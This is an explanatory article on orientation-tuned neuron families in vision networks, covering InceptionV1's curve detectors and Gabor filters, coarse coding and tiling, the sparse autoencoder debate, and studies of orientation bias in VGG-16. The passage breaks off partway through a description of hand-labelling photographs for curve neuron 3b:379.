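# Curve detectors and other orientation-tuned neuron families in vision networks

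## Orientation tuning and what it means for neurons to tile a variable

A neuron, biological or artificial, is orientation-tuned if it responds most strongly to a pattern at one angle and less as the pattern turns away from that angle. Physiologists discovered orientation tuning in the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. Networks trained to classify photographs also develop it without being designed to, and they tend to do so in groups of neurons. One neuron in a group responds to a curve that bulges upwards, another to the same curve turned somewhat clockwise, and so on around the circle. The best-studied groups are in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 that a team at OpenAI examined neuron by neuron in a series of articles for the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021.

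Those findings have become evidence in a newer debate about sparse autoencoders, models that break a network's activity down into a large learned set of parts. Many researchers now study networks with sparse autoencoders, which often cut a continuous quantity such as an angle into many narrow slices. Researchers disagree about whether the slices exist in the network itself or are created by the autoencoder. The Distill team found slices in single neurons, without using a sparse autoencoder.

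### The early layers of InceptionV1

A convolutional layer turns one stack of number grids into another. For the first layer the incoming stack is the photograph itself, with one grid each for red, green and blue. Each neuron in the layer has a small window of weights. At a given position in the image it multiplies the numbers under the window by those weights, sums them and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation at that position. A ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, x), then sets negative values to zero. For neuron j at position p:

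output_j(p) = max(0, b_j + Σ_i Σ_Δ W_ij(Δ) · x_i(p + Δ))

Here x_i is the i-th incoming grid, Δ runs over the cells of the window, the W are the weights and b_j is the bias.

The window slides over the whole image with the same weights, so a neuron's output is a grid, called a channel or feature map. In this literature, "neuron" means the whole channel, so a curve detector is the same neuron in the top left corner of a photograph as in the bottom right.

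Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that a network without convolution learns the same filter repeatedly for different places in the image. Convolution avoids this by applying one filter at every position, but it doesn't rotate the filter, so a network that needs to respond to curves at many angles has to learn a separate neuron for each angle.

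*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, as a network with 22 layers of weights and a ReLU after every convolution. The Distill articles focus on the first five layers, which have 1,056 neurons in total.

| Layer | Window | Neurons | Output grid | Typical patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 64 | 112×112 | small striped edge filters, colour contrasts |
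| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 64 | 56×56 | edges, whichever side is dark |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 192 | 56×56 | lines, tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | several | 256 | 28×28 | early curves, small circles, texture changes |
| mixed3b | several | 480 | 28×28 | curves, spirals, object boundaries |

The two "mixed" layers each run several branches in parallel, with 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions and a pooling branch, and stack the results. In the 3×3 and 5×5 branches, a 1×1 convolution first reduces the number of incoming channels. The Distill articles show the weights between two neurons in such a branch by multiplying the weights of the two convolutions. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening article of the series, notes that this ignores a ReLU between them.

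Szegedy's team trained the network to assign each photograph in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, to one of 1,000 categories. Some categories are as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, but the task never requires the network to report an angle. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), the main study of the curve neurons, stresses how odd it is that training produced them anyway.

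### Tuning curves, from cats to channels

An experimenter measures a tuning curve by varying one property of a stimulus across its range, holding the others fixed, and plotting the neuron's response. If that property is orientation, the angle at the peak is the neuron's preferred orientation. For an artificial neuron, the experimenter can plot either the pre-activation or the output after the ReLU. The pre-activation curve also shows how far below zero the pre-activation is when the output is zero, but the next layer receives only the part above zero.

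The method comes from physiology. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat circular spots of light and dark while recording from its visual cortex, but the neurons did not fire. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that after several hours on one cell, they slid a black dot into the ophthalmoscope and the cell abruptly began to fire. They went on to establish that a single cell responds most to a bar of one orientation, as *An adaptable neuromorphic model of orientation selectivity based on floating gate dynamics* summarizes. Physiologists still measure orientation selectivity in much the same way, with moving bars or drifting stripes, and *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* reports that they have found it in every mammal they have examined, including marsupials.

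Their measurements also show that some cells respond equally to a tilted bar whether it moves up and to the right (45 degrees) or down and to the left (225 degrees), while others do not. The bar's orientation is the same in both cases, but its direction of motion is opposite. Orientation therefore repeats every 180 degrees, and direction every 360.

Still shapes also differ in how far they must turn before they look the same again. A straight line looks the same after turning 180 degrees about its midpoint, so line detectors have only half a circle to cover. A curve needs a full turn, since half a turn changes an arch into a bowl. Half a turn also swaps the dark and light sides of an edge, so an edge neuron's response repeats every 180 degrees if it doesn't depend on which side is dark, and every 360 degrees if it does. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance*, Olah and colleagues put line and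 edge detectors among the features that wrap at 180 degrees, and they mention detectors for cross-hatched textures that wrap at 90. The spacing between neurons depends on this period. Ten evenly spaced neurons are 36 degrees apart if the pattern repeats after a full turn, and 18 degrees apart if it repeats after half a turn.

### Families and tiling

*Zoom In* uses "neuron family" to mean a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. Rotation is the most common variation in early vision, though families also vary in hue and scale. Mathematicians call this regularity equivariance. A function f is equivariant if, for every transformation g in some group, f(g·x) = g·f(x). If a family has ten members evenly spaced around the full circle, rotating the image by 36 degrees should give the same ten responses, each moved one place along the family. In real networks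 this holds only roughly. Some families are missing rotated copies, and one member may be wired slightly differently from the rest.

Tiling also requires that the neurons' tuning ranges together cover the variable. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, define it as localised features with overlapping ranges whose joint activity encodes a position, an idea taken from the study of neural populations in the brain. The term is slightly misleading because floor tiles do not overlap, whereas the overlap here is central to encoding the position.

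A small model shows why. Its numbers come from a formula and are not measurements of InceptionV1. Ten units stand 36 degrees apart around the full circle. A unit whose preferred orientation lies d degrees from the stimulus responds with

r(d) = (cos d − cos 45°) / (1 − cos 45°) if d is under 45 degrees, and 0 otherwise.

The response is 1 at the preferred orientation and falls to zero 45 degrees to either side. A single ReLU neuron can compute it from the cosine and sine of the stimulus angle. Its pre-activation is about 3.41 cos d − 2.41, where d is the stimulus's angle from the preferred orientation, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Three neighbouring units then respond as follows.

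| Stimulus angle | Unit at −36° | Unit at 0° | Unit at 36° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 10° | 0 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 11° | 0 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 18° | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The unit at 0 degrees gives a response of 0.95 to a stimulus at 10 degrees, but it would respond equally to one at −10. The response of the unit at 36 distinguishes the two. If the stimulus moves from 10 to 11 degrees, the first unit's response drops by about 0.01 and the second's rises by nearly 0.03. A later neuron that could detect differences of 0.01 could therefore place the angle to within half a degree, even though the units are spaced 36 degrees apart. Most of that precision comes from the unit at 36, because the stimulus is further from that unit's peak, and tuning curves are flat near the peak and steep on the sides.

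This is coarse coding, in which several broadly tuned units jointly represent a value more finely than their spacing suggests. The model makes the scheme look somewhat better than it is, since it has no noise and holds the strength of the stimulus fixed. Variation in strength is another reason to read units together, because a single unit can respond equally to a faint curve at its preferred angle and a bold curve at a different angle. If faintness shrinks two units' responses by the same factor, their ratio still gives the angle.

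The same ten numbers are also the coordinates of a point in a ten-dimensional space. As the stimulus turns through 360 degrees, the point travels along a closed loop and returns to its start. Researchers call such a loop a feature manifold, meaning the continuous curve or surface that activations trace as a variable changes. The table is equally consistent with describing the model as ten detectors or as one loop that ten axes divide into overlapping stretches.

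### Sparse autoencoders and the dispute

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model trained on the activations of a finished network. Researchers usually train one because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In*, for example, describes an InceptionV1 neuron that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The SAE takes the vector x of all the neurons' activations at one image position and computes a longer vector z = ReLU(xW), whose entries are called latents. It then rebuilds the activations as zD, a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each latent. Training minimises ‖x − zD‖² + λR(z), where the first term measures reconstruction error and R(z) penalises having many active latents. Neither term measures what the rest of the network does with x. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method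 to the same five early layers, with eight latents for every neuron the SAE read in mixed3a and mixed3b.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) cannot represent a loop with one latent, because each latent is a single direction. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways it can use several. A few latents can span the space that contains the loop and stay active together all the way around it, or many latents can each cover a short stretch. To see which happens, they trained SAEs with 512 latents on synthetic data built from known shapes embedded in a 128-dimensional space. When about four latents were active per data point, a compact group captured each shape. With more active, redundant latents represented the same shape, and with fewer, the SAE split it across unrelated groups. The number of pieces an SAE splits a shape into therefore depends partly on how many active latents the researcher allows.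 *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives another reason for the splitting, which is that an SAE can slightly lower its loss by using extra latents on a manifold, possibly missing rarer features as a result.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) makes the strong claim that, for InceptionV1's curves, the multiplicity of SAE latents is "an artifact of the featurizer—not a property of the network". An obvious objection is that the curve neurons were narrow and numerous before anyone fitted an SAE to them. Some of Gorton's latents closely match those neurons and others fill gaps between them, which suggests that the SAE recovers more of what is already in the network. But on Fel and colleagues' account, the neurons, too, give only a fractured view of one continuous object. Cammarata, the first author of the 2020 curve study,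 co-wrote the paper.

That answer moves the argument from the SAE to the neurons. It also depends on activations being sums of a few points on low-dimensional surfaces, which Fel and colleagues present only as a hypothesis.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

The claim that neurons tile orientation can mean that individual neurons are tuned to orientation, that together they cover all orientations, or that the network uses these neurons as its units. People can agree that the neurons are tuned and cover all orientations but disagree about whether the network uses them as its units.

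Tuning is the easiest of these to test. An experimenter can draw curves at every angle and record the responses, or search ImageNet for the photographs that excite a neuron most. Feature visualisation, in which an optimiser adjusts an image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible, adds causal evidence because each change to the image is there because it raised the response. The claim that a neuron is tuned to curves fails if it responds as strongly to something unrelated. A tuning curve alone cannot rule that out, because it covers only the stimuli the experimenter chose to draw, so *Curve Detectors* also samples ordinary photographs at every level of response.

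Testing whether a family of neurons covers every orientation requires plotting all their tuning curves on a single axis. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe a version of this test in which the experimenter rotates photographs that excite one curve detector and checks that the next starts to fire as the first stops. Gaps count against coverage, and the real curve detectors leave a few. Coverage is less impressive than it may seem, because enough broad tuning curves scattered at random around a circle would also cover it. The researchers also assembled the families themselves after studying the neurons at length, so a tidy circle is partly a result of their sorting.

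Whether the network uses the neurons as units depends on its weights. A family could be tuned and complete but still matter little if later layers gave it weights near zero. *Zoom In* gives three arguments against this for curve detectors: the incoming weights can be read as a method for detecting curves, later neurons such as circle detectors use the curve detectors as expected, and hand-set weights based on this understanding largely reproduce the original behaviour. This is good evidence that a description in terms of neurons works, but it does not show that the description in terms of a loop fails.

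*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of neurons that respond where a fine texture meets a smooth one, each for its own direction of change. Neurons in the next layer that detect object boundaries respond mostly regardless of which side is fine, and give similar weights to detectors that face opposite ways. One can describe this equally well as a union of two separate detectors or as reading off the part of a continuous signal that repeats every 180 degrees.

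Silencing a single neuron doesn't settle whether the next layer reads that neuron on its own or the whole loop. Removing the unit at 0 degrees from the ten-unit model impairs later responses to stimuli near 0 in either case. The pattern of outgoing weights across a family is more informative. Weights that rise and fall smoothly with preferred orientation are consistent with a next layer that reads a position on a loop. If a later neuron instead weighted one member heavily and gave little weight to neighbours that respond to nearly the same curves, the case for treating the neurons as units would be stronger.

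## Edge and line filters in the first layers, and how evenly they cover orientation

The first layer of a vision network is the easiest place to look for neurons that divide up orientation. Its weights multiply pixel values directly, so a researcher can display each neuron's weights as a small picture. In most trained networks, many of these pictures show a patch of light and dark stripes that fades towards its edges, at a different angle from one neuron to the next. The pattern is close to a Gabor function, which is a wave multiplied by a bell curve:

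g(x, y) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + φ)

with u = x cos θ + y sin θ and v = −x sin θ + y cos θ

The coordinates x and y give a pixel's position relative to the centre of the patch. The second line rotates these coordinates by the angle θ, so that u runs across the stripes and v along them.

| Parameter | Effect on the filter |
|---|---|
| θ, orientation | turns the whole patch |
| λ, wavelength | sets the width of one light-and-dark cycle |
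| φ, phase | slides the stripes under the bell curve |
| σ, width | sets the size of the bell curve |
| γ, aspect ratio | stretches the patch along the stripes if it is below 1 |

Loxley (2013), in *Learning dictionary statistics from natural images*, also counts five parameters for a Gabor function and notes that these functions describe the simple cells of the primary visual cortex.

Phase determines whether the filter responds to a line or an edge. At φ = 0°, the filter has a light stripe down the middle with dark stripes on either side, so it responds to a thin bright line. At φ = 90°, one side of the centre is light and the other is dark, so it responds to an edge.

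The formula also fixes how sharply the filter is tuned. Suppose the bell curve is round (γ = 1) and an experimenter shows the filter a striped grating of its own wavelength, turned d degrees from the filter's angle. As the grating slides past, the highest pre-activation it produces is approximately proportional to

A(d) = exp(−2(2πσ/λ)² · sin²(d/2))

The response falls to half its maximum at about 22 degrees if σ is half a wavelength, and at about 44 degrees if σ is a quarter of a wavelength. A small patch has room for only a few stripes, so a filter that small cannot distinguish angles finely. The windows in the first layer of InceptionV1 are only seven pixels wide, so we should expect broad tuning there.

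Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, count 28 Gabor filters among the 64 neurons in that layer, conv2d0, following the Distill team's sorting. Gabor filters and colour contrast detectors together make up 85% of the layer, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, which leaves about ten neurons in neither group. The real filters are rougher than the Gabor formula, but they are cleaner in another version of the network, trained with the TF-Slim software library. Olah and colleagues think the likely reason is batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training and improves the signal that reaches the early layers. Some of the roughness is probably an accident of how Szegedy's team trained the original network.

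Most Gabor filters have a partner with nearly the same weights but the opposite sign. The partner is useful because the ReLU removes negative values. If a filter's pre-activation is s, the filter outputs max(0, s) and its partner outputs max(0, −s). Subtracting the partner's output from the filter's recovers s. This is a simple example of several neurons together representing one continuous quantity.

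The pairing also reduces the number of distinct angles. If the 28 filters formed 14 pairs, all with the same wavelength and phase apart from sign, spacing the pairs evenly over 180 degrees would put them about 13 degrees apart. The real filters also differ in wavelength and phase, so the gaps between filters that share both must be wider. With tuning as broad as the formula implies, every angle would still get a response if the gaps were 20 or 30 degrees.

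### Complex Gabors and line detectors

Neurons in the next layer, conv2d1, have a 1×1 window, so each can only combine different channels at the same position. That is enough to make a neuron indifferent to which side of an edge is dark. A neuron that gives equal positive weights to a Gabor filter and its negative partner receives

max(0, s) + max(0, −s) = |s|

which is the same whether the edge runs from dark to light or from light to dark. The sum still drops to zero at positions where s is zero. Adding a second pair, with phases 90 degrees away from the first, fills in those positions. If a sliding grating gives the two pairs pre-activations of cos a and sin a, the total is |cos a| + |sin a|, which stays between 1 and about 1.41 wherever the stripes are. The result responds to an edge or stripe at one angle, with little regard for its exact position or polarity.

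InceptionV1 has a family of such neurons, which the Distill team named complex Gabors after the complex cells of the visual cortex. The learned versions are less exact than this calculation and draw on several Gabor filters at similar angles. Between the two layers, the network also keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, which further reduces the effect of position. Polarity no longer affects these neurons, so their tuning repeats every 180 degrees. Dey and colleagues list the Distill team's other conv2d1 groups as plain Gabors, colour contrast, low-frequency, multicolour, colour and hatch neurons, and an uncategorised remainder.

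Line detectors appear in the third layer, conv2d2, and make up about a quarter of its 192 neurons. They respond more to a single long line than to a patch of stripes. The layer's 3×3 window lets a neuron add up responses from neighbouring positions, so it can detect a row of short pieces at the same angle.

Line detectors also receive input from colour contrast neurons. Olah and colleagues found that a nearly horizontal line detector has positive weights from neurons that detect a colour change across a horizontal border, whatever the two colours are, and negative weights from those that detect a change across a vertical border. For the vertical line detector, the signs are reversed. The weights rotate with the preferred orientation, as one would expect if the two neurons are rotated copies of each other. Later layers build curve detectors partly from line detectors like these.

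### Why the copies are rotated and not shifted

InceptionV1 needs separate neurons to detect an edge at different angles, but not at different positions, because convolution applies the same weights across the whole image. In a fully connected network, each neuron has its own weight for every pixel, so learning to detect an edge on the left of a photograph doesn't help the network detect the same edge on the right. It has to learn shifted copies of the same detector.

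Convolution reduces the number of weights a layer needs by using the same filters at every position. The 64 filters of conv2d0 have 7 × 7 × 3 × 64 = 9,408 weights, excluding biases, and the layer applies them at 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions. If each position had its own 7×7 filters, the layer would need about 118 million weights. Convolution does not share weights across orientations, so a filter at 30 degrees and a filter at 60 degrees have separate weights.

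Sparse coding rebuilds an image as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a learned dictionary. Ordinary dictionaries trained on photographs consist mostly of edge detectors repeated at many positions, sizes and angles. In *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, subtitled "One Gabor to Rule them All", Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011) built changes of size and angle into the model, as well as position. Training adjusted only one pattern, and the model generated every dictionary entry by scaling, rotating and moving it.

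Both kinds of model learned from 5,000 colour photographs from CIFAR-10, each 32 pixels on a side. The single-pattern model learned a Gabor-like edge, for which a hundred images were more than enough. With dictionaries of 500 to 4,000 entries, it rebuilt new images about as accurately as ordinary sparse coding while using about half as many active entries. The larger ordinary dictionaries had so little data to learn from that many of their entries were copies of whole training photographs.

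This is strong evidence that rotated edge filters are redundant, meaning that one template and an angle can replace them. But the evidence comes from reconstructing images, and separate filters may be useful to a classifier for other reasons. Bergstra and colleagues also fixed the range of rotations in advance, so their experiment could not show whether natural images require some angles more than others. Loxley's model, by contrast, treats orientation and the other Gabor parameters as random variables and learns their joint distribution from natural images.

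Whether oriented filters develop also depends on how many neurons a network's early layers have. Lindsey, Ganguli and Deny (2018), in *Identifying the constraints and redundancies shaping the retinal code*, trained classifiers with early layers of different sizes. Oriented filters developed when those layers had many more neurons than the image had pixels. When the researchers cut the layers down severely, to imitate the limited number of fibres in the optic nerve, round filters developed instead, which compare a central spot with its surroundings and have no preferred angle. By their measure, which counts each position separately, conv2d0 is very large, since its 64 grids of 112×112 hold 16 times as many values as a 224×224 photograph has pixels.

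### Measuring a layer without choosing the neurons

The Distill team sorted these families by hand and regarded some as only convenient categories. A neuron that doesn't fit well into a family's circle of orientations is likely to end up in another family or in none. Selection also affects the illustrations. Olah and colleagues say they chose the four neurons in one diagram of curve detectors for their clean weights and even spacing. A fair estimate of how evenly a layer covers orientation needs to include every neuron in it, even those that are hard to classify.

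Dey and colleagues looked for the variables that matter in a layer without first choosing neurons. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the whole layer's activations at one random position in each. They then applied independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions in the data that vary independently of one another, and generated images for points along each direction to see what changed. They also tested ICA on an artificial bank of 28 Gabor filters, where they already knew the variables. ICA recovered frequency, angle and phase, while principal component analysis missed angle. ICA also found all three variables in conv2d0 and conv2d1.

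Orientation therefore seems to be a major source of variation in these layers as a whole. But Dey and colleagues judged the generated images by eye, knowing which variables they hoped to see, and they themselves warn of confirmation bias. Their method is also a poor test of how evenly the filters cover orientation. An ICA component runs in a straight line between opposite patterns, while orientation is circular, so a single component can only contrast some angles with others.

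Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience*, directly measured the tuning curves of units at every stage of VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier with 16 layers of weights. A unit in their study is one neuron at one position in the image, so a single convolutional filter contributes many units.

To make each test image, they rotated a photograph by a random angle, kept only a band of orientations about 11.5 degrees wide, and scrambled the phases, which left a texture running in one direction. They made 48 such images at each of 180 angles, one degree apart, and repeated the procedure with four different sets of photographs. A unit's tuning curve was its average output, after the ReLU, at each angle. They fitted each curve with a von Mises function, a bell curve that wraps around a circle, adjusting its centre, width, height and baseline.

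Henderson and Serences left about 30% of units out of their analysis of preferred orientations because a bell-shaped curve did not fit their tuning well. A fit passed if it explained more than 40% of the variation in the tuning curve, averaged over the four image sets. This standard is fairly lenient, so the roughly 70% of units that passed include many whose tuning is only approximately bell-shaped. A unit with two peaks, such as one that responds to both arms of a corner, could fail even if it is strongly selective for orientation, so the excluded units are not necessarily all indifferent to orientation.

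Among the units with good fits, preferred orientations in the first layer clustered at seemingly random angles. The layer has only 64 filters, and the histogram counts each one thousands of times, which helps explain the clustering. In the middle and deep layers, narrow peaks appeared at vertical and horizontal, and the most sharply tuned units mostly preferred these orientations too. A network with random weights had no such surplus of vertical and horizontal units.

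Animals have a similar bias. Cats and macaques have more neurons tuned to vertical and horizontal orientations than to diagonal ones, and many species distinguish small changes of angle best near vertical and horizontal. Psychologists call this difference in perception the oblique effect.

To find out how well a layer could distinguish small changes, Henderson and Serences computed its Fisher information,

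FI(θ) = Σ_i f_i′(θ)² / v_i(θ)

where f_i′ is the slope of unit i's tuning curve at angle θ and v_i is the variance of its responses to different images at that angle. A steep, reliable curve contributes a lot and a flat or erratic one contributes little. In the deep layers the information was highest about 5 degrees to either side of vertical and horizontal, and dipped at the exact vertical and horizontal. The dip follows from where the units sit: many sharply tuned units peak at precisely those angles, and a tuning curve is flat at its peak. Henderson and Serences suggest that a network trained to recognise objects may benefit more from detecting a vertical edge than from measuring how far it leans.

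The bias toward vertical and horizontal appeared with both filtered photographs and fine, regular gratings, but its increase with depth is less certain. With the gratings, many first-layer units already responded most strongly to vertical or horizontal, and the proportion changed little in later layers. The filtered photographs contained mostly coarse patterns, which early layers register poorly because their windows are small, so the test with photographs may have missed a bias in the first layer.

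### Training on rotated photographs

Photographs contain more vertical and horizontal edges than diagonal ones because of features such as buildings, horizons and trees. A network's bias toward those orientations could come from the photographs, or from the square grid on which both pixels and filters lie. To separate the two, Henderson and Serences trained twelve VGG-16 networks from scratch, four on upright photographs, four on photographs rotated by 22.5 degrees and four on photographs rotated by 45 degrees. They hid the borders of each picture with a soft circular mask, since the borders would have added straight edges. They also left out the usual random mirror flips to preserve the original mix of orientations.

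The bias rotated with the training photographs. In the networks trained at 45 degrees, preferred orientations and the most sharply tuned units clustered on the diagonals. In those trained at 22.5 degrees, the clusters were 22.5 degrees from vertical and horizontal. The shifted biases were about as strong as the upright one. An untrained network had a faint preference for vertical and horizontal in its deepest layers, but the pretrained network's bias there was more than five times as large. The networks trained for the experiment had the right answer among their five best guesses only about 60% of the time, perhaps because their training left out flips and similar image adjustments. The pretrained VGG-16 had a very similar upright bias, so poor performance is unlikely to explain it.

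Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, found a less complete shift. They measured how much a whole layer's output changes when a Gabor pattern turns slightly:

D(θ) = Σ_i (∂y_i/∂θ)²

where y_i is the activation of unit i. They applied this to VGG-16, to ResNet18 (a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers) and to a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another largely without convolution. All three were most sensitive near vertical and horizontal, and the effect grew with depth. It was absent at random initial weights and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the trained ones.

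After retraining on photographs rotated by 45 degrees, the convolutional networks became more sensitive to diagonals and less sensitive to vertical and horizontal orientations, but kept part of their original bias. Benjamin and colleagues traced at least some of this remaining bias to pooling, the step that merges neighbouring positions to shrink the grid. Overlapping pooling windows, like those in the older network AlexNet, sample a rectangular grid more than once, which by itself favours vertical and horizontal. The researchers did not retrain the transformer because of the cost, so the cause of its bias was not tested.

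Pooling may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since the pooling windows overlap in ResNet18 but not in VGG-16. The studies also used different test images and measures, so a direct comparison is risky. Neither study measured InceptionV1, but its pooling windows also overlap, so some of any vertical and horizontal bias in its families would likely come from the grid.

Benjamin and colleagues tested the effect of image statistics on sensitivity to hue, which the grid cannot affect. When they trained ResNet18 on photographs with all hues shifted by 90 degrees around the colour wheel, its hue sensitivity shifted correspondingly. Together with the results from rotated photographs, this is convincing evidence that training statistics shape which hues and orientations a network is most sensitive to, even if they do not account for all of the orientation bias.

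*Orientation bias and abstraction in working memory* (2025) uses whole objects rather than the stripes of earlier work. It shows 144 objects in 16 orientations to several convolutional networks and vision transformers, and compares their activations with two idealised patterns of bias. One pattern repeats every 180 degrees and the other every 360. An object's main axis is at the same angle whether the object is upright or upside down, so the comparison can separate a bias about line angle from a bias about which way up an object is. Because the paper measures the similarity of whole layers' activations, it cannot show how single units' preferred orientations are distributed, as Henderson and Serences did for VGG-16.

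### Why common angles get more sensitivity

Benjamin and colleagues attribute the oblique effect in their networks to gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the error fastest. A standard explanation for the effect in animals is that a brain with limited resources should devote more of them to common stimuli. Benjamin and colleagues doubt that networks need such a limit, because theirs show the bias with no internal noise during testing and with layers that have more units than the image has pixels.

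Their simplest example is a linear network that learns to reproduce its own input. A perfect solution exists, the identity matrix, which treats every component of the image equally. Gradient descent reaches it unevenly. For a single layer that starts at zero, the strength σ with which the network passes on a component of variance v after training time t is

σ(t) = 1 − exp(−vt)

At t = 0.5, a component with variance 4 has reached 0.86, while one with variance 1 has reached only 0.39. At t = 5, both are above 0.99. Components that vary strongly across the training images are learned first, so stopping training early enough leaves a bias towards them.

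Benjamin and colleagues also tested a small nonlinear network that sorted gratings into 60 orientation classes, each 3 degrees wide. Some angles appeared more often than others in training. To ensure that the frequent angles were not more informative overall, they added errors to the labels until every angle contributed the same total information. The network still became more sensitive to the frequent angles.

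The way VGG-16 changed during training fits this account reasonably well. Henderson and Serences found a pronounced bias after 50,000 of 400,000 training steps, before accuracy had levelled off. By their main measure, the bias was generally strongest at around 100,000 steps and then declined, as it would if less common angles were catching up. But the exact mathematics covers only linear networks, and Benjamin and colleagues caution that it cannot be used to specify which features a nonlinear network will learn first.

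### Gaps, density and the shape of the loop

The whole-layer studies give much stronger evidence that units cover every orientation than that they cover orientations evenly. In VGG-16, sensitivity is lower on the diagonals but not absent, and broad tuning curves make gaps unlikely. The density of units closely follows the distribution of orientations in the training photographs, at least from the middle layers on. These layers are therefore not sets of identical detectors at equal steps, though some hand-sorted families within them come close.

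The unevenness also appears in the layer's activations as a whole, which trace a loop as the stimulus turns. Benjamin and colleagues' D(θ) is the squared speed of movement along this loop. It is higher near vertical, where each degree of stimulus rotation changes the activations more. D(θ) would stay the same if the activations were described with rotated axes, so it cannot be used to tell whether the network's own neurons are a natural way to divide the loop. The preferred orientations that Henderson and Serences fitted do depend on the neurons, and they cluster at the same angles.

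Henderson and Serences also used principal component analysis to examine the loop that activations trace as orientation changes. In the first layer, two components that rose and fell like a sine and a cosine captured most of the effect of orientation, and the loop was close to a circle. Two numbers are enough to specify a point on that circle, so the layer's 64 filters are highly redundant as a record of angle alone. In deeper layers, the loop's shape reflects the uneven coverage of orientation. At fc6, the first of the fully connected layers near the end of the network, the component curves had steep stretches and sharp points near vertical and horizontal, and describing them took more components.

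A whole layer can therefore be only approximately equivariant to rotation. If a photograph of a lamp post is rotated by 45 degrees, its long edge moves from angles covered by many sharply tuned units to angles covered by fewer, more broadly tuned units, so the pattern of responses changes shape as well as position.

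## The ten curve detectors of InceptionV1: what they respond to

Ten of the 480 neurons in mixed3b respond to curves, each at a different angle. Nick Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI expected to understand these neurons in about a week but spent months on them. They chose curves partly because many researchers doubt that neurons in later layers detect anything a person could name, although most accept that a network's first layer learns edge filters. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, and a computer can generate them at any angle and curvature, so it is easy to test in detail whether a neuron detects them.

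According to Olah and colleagues, the ten neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, a little over a quarter of the width of a 224-pixel photograph. They left out neurons that respond to sharp corners or to larger shapes made of curves, such as circles, spirals and S-shapes, so the number ten depends partly on how they defined the family.

Cammarata's team separated four claims that someone might be making by calling these neurons curve detectors.

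| Claim | What it means |
|---|---|
| Causality | The neuron responds to the curve itself, not to something that tends to appear alongside curves. |
| Generality | It responds to many kinds of curve, with a wide range of radii and any colour, brightness or texture. |
| Purity | It has no meaningful second function. |
| Family | Together, the neurons cover every orientation. |

A neuron would fail on causality if it fired for clock hands, which appear alongside curves because clocks are round, and on purity if it responded to some unrelated texture as well as to curves.

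### Photographs that excite one neuron

The team did much of their work with photographs on a single neuron, number 379 in mixed3b (written 3b:379). Some of the experiments took hours of manual labour and would have been slow to repeat for all ten neurons. The results apply to the other nine only insofar as those are rotated copies of 3b:379.

The first evidence came from feature visualisation, which always produced a curve for these neurons, even when the objective included a term that rewarded varied images. With that term, a neuron that responded about equally to two unrelated things should have produced images of both. The curves had bright, contrasting colours on their two sides and small lines crossing them at right angles.

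However, an optimised image shows only what excites a neuron most, and the neuron could also respond weakly to something quite different. To check for this, the team recorded the responses of 3b:379 across ImageNet. Its pre-activation averaged about −200 and rose above zero in only 11% of cases, so the neuron is inactive most of the time. Above zero, the distribution had an exponential tail, so each equal increase in activation reduced the number of cases by about the same factor.

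The team then sampled photographs at random from every part of this distribution, including the part below zero.

| Pre-activation of 3b:379 | Typical photographs |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | curves similar to the one in the feature visualisation |
| Weakly positive | imperfect curves, for example too flat or at a slightly wrong angle |
| Near zero | straight lines or no arcs at all, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
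| Strongly negative | curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation |

The last two rows look alike after the ReLU, but a curve facing the wrong way lowers the neuron's pre-activation more than a photograph with no curve does. This difference helps explain what the neuron computes.

Photographs contain many things, so even a consistent set of examples can mislead. Many of the images that excite 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, and someone who saw only those might conclude that it detects clocks. The team checked what caused the response using attribution, which divides a neuron's response among its inputs. They calculated the contribution of a mixed3a neuron at one position by multiplying its activation there by its weight to 3b:379, again leaving out the ReLU between the two convolutions.

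The team generated images that would excite the mixed3a neurons in proportion to the size of their contributions to 3b:379. They used absolute values so that the images would also show what had suppressed 3b:379. The images traced curves in the photographs, which suggests that the neuron responds to a clock's round shape rather than recognizing the object as a clock.

### Labelling 800 photographs by hand

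Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by eye, without seeing how strongly each had activated 3b:379. He drew a fixed number of images at random from each band of activation, with bands 100 units wide, and gave each image one of four labels:

- **Curve:** a curve at about the neuron's preferred orientation that crosses most of the image.
- **Imperfect curve:** a similar curve with a clear defect, such as being too flat or having a corner in it.
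- **Unrelated:** no curve.
- **Opposing curve:** a curve more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

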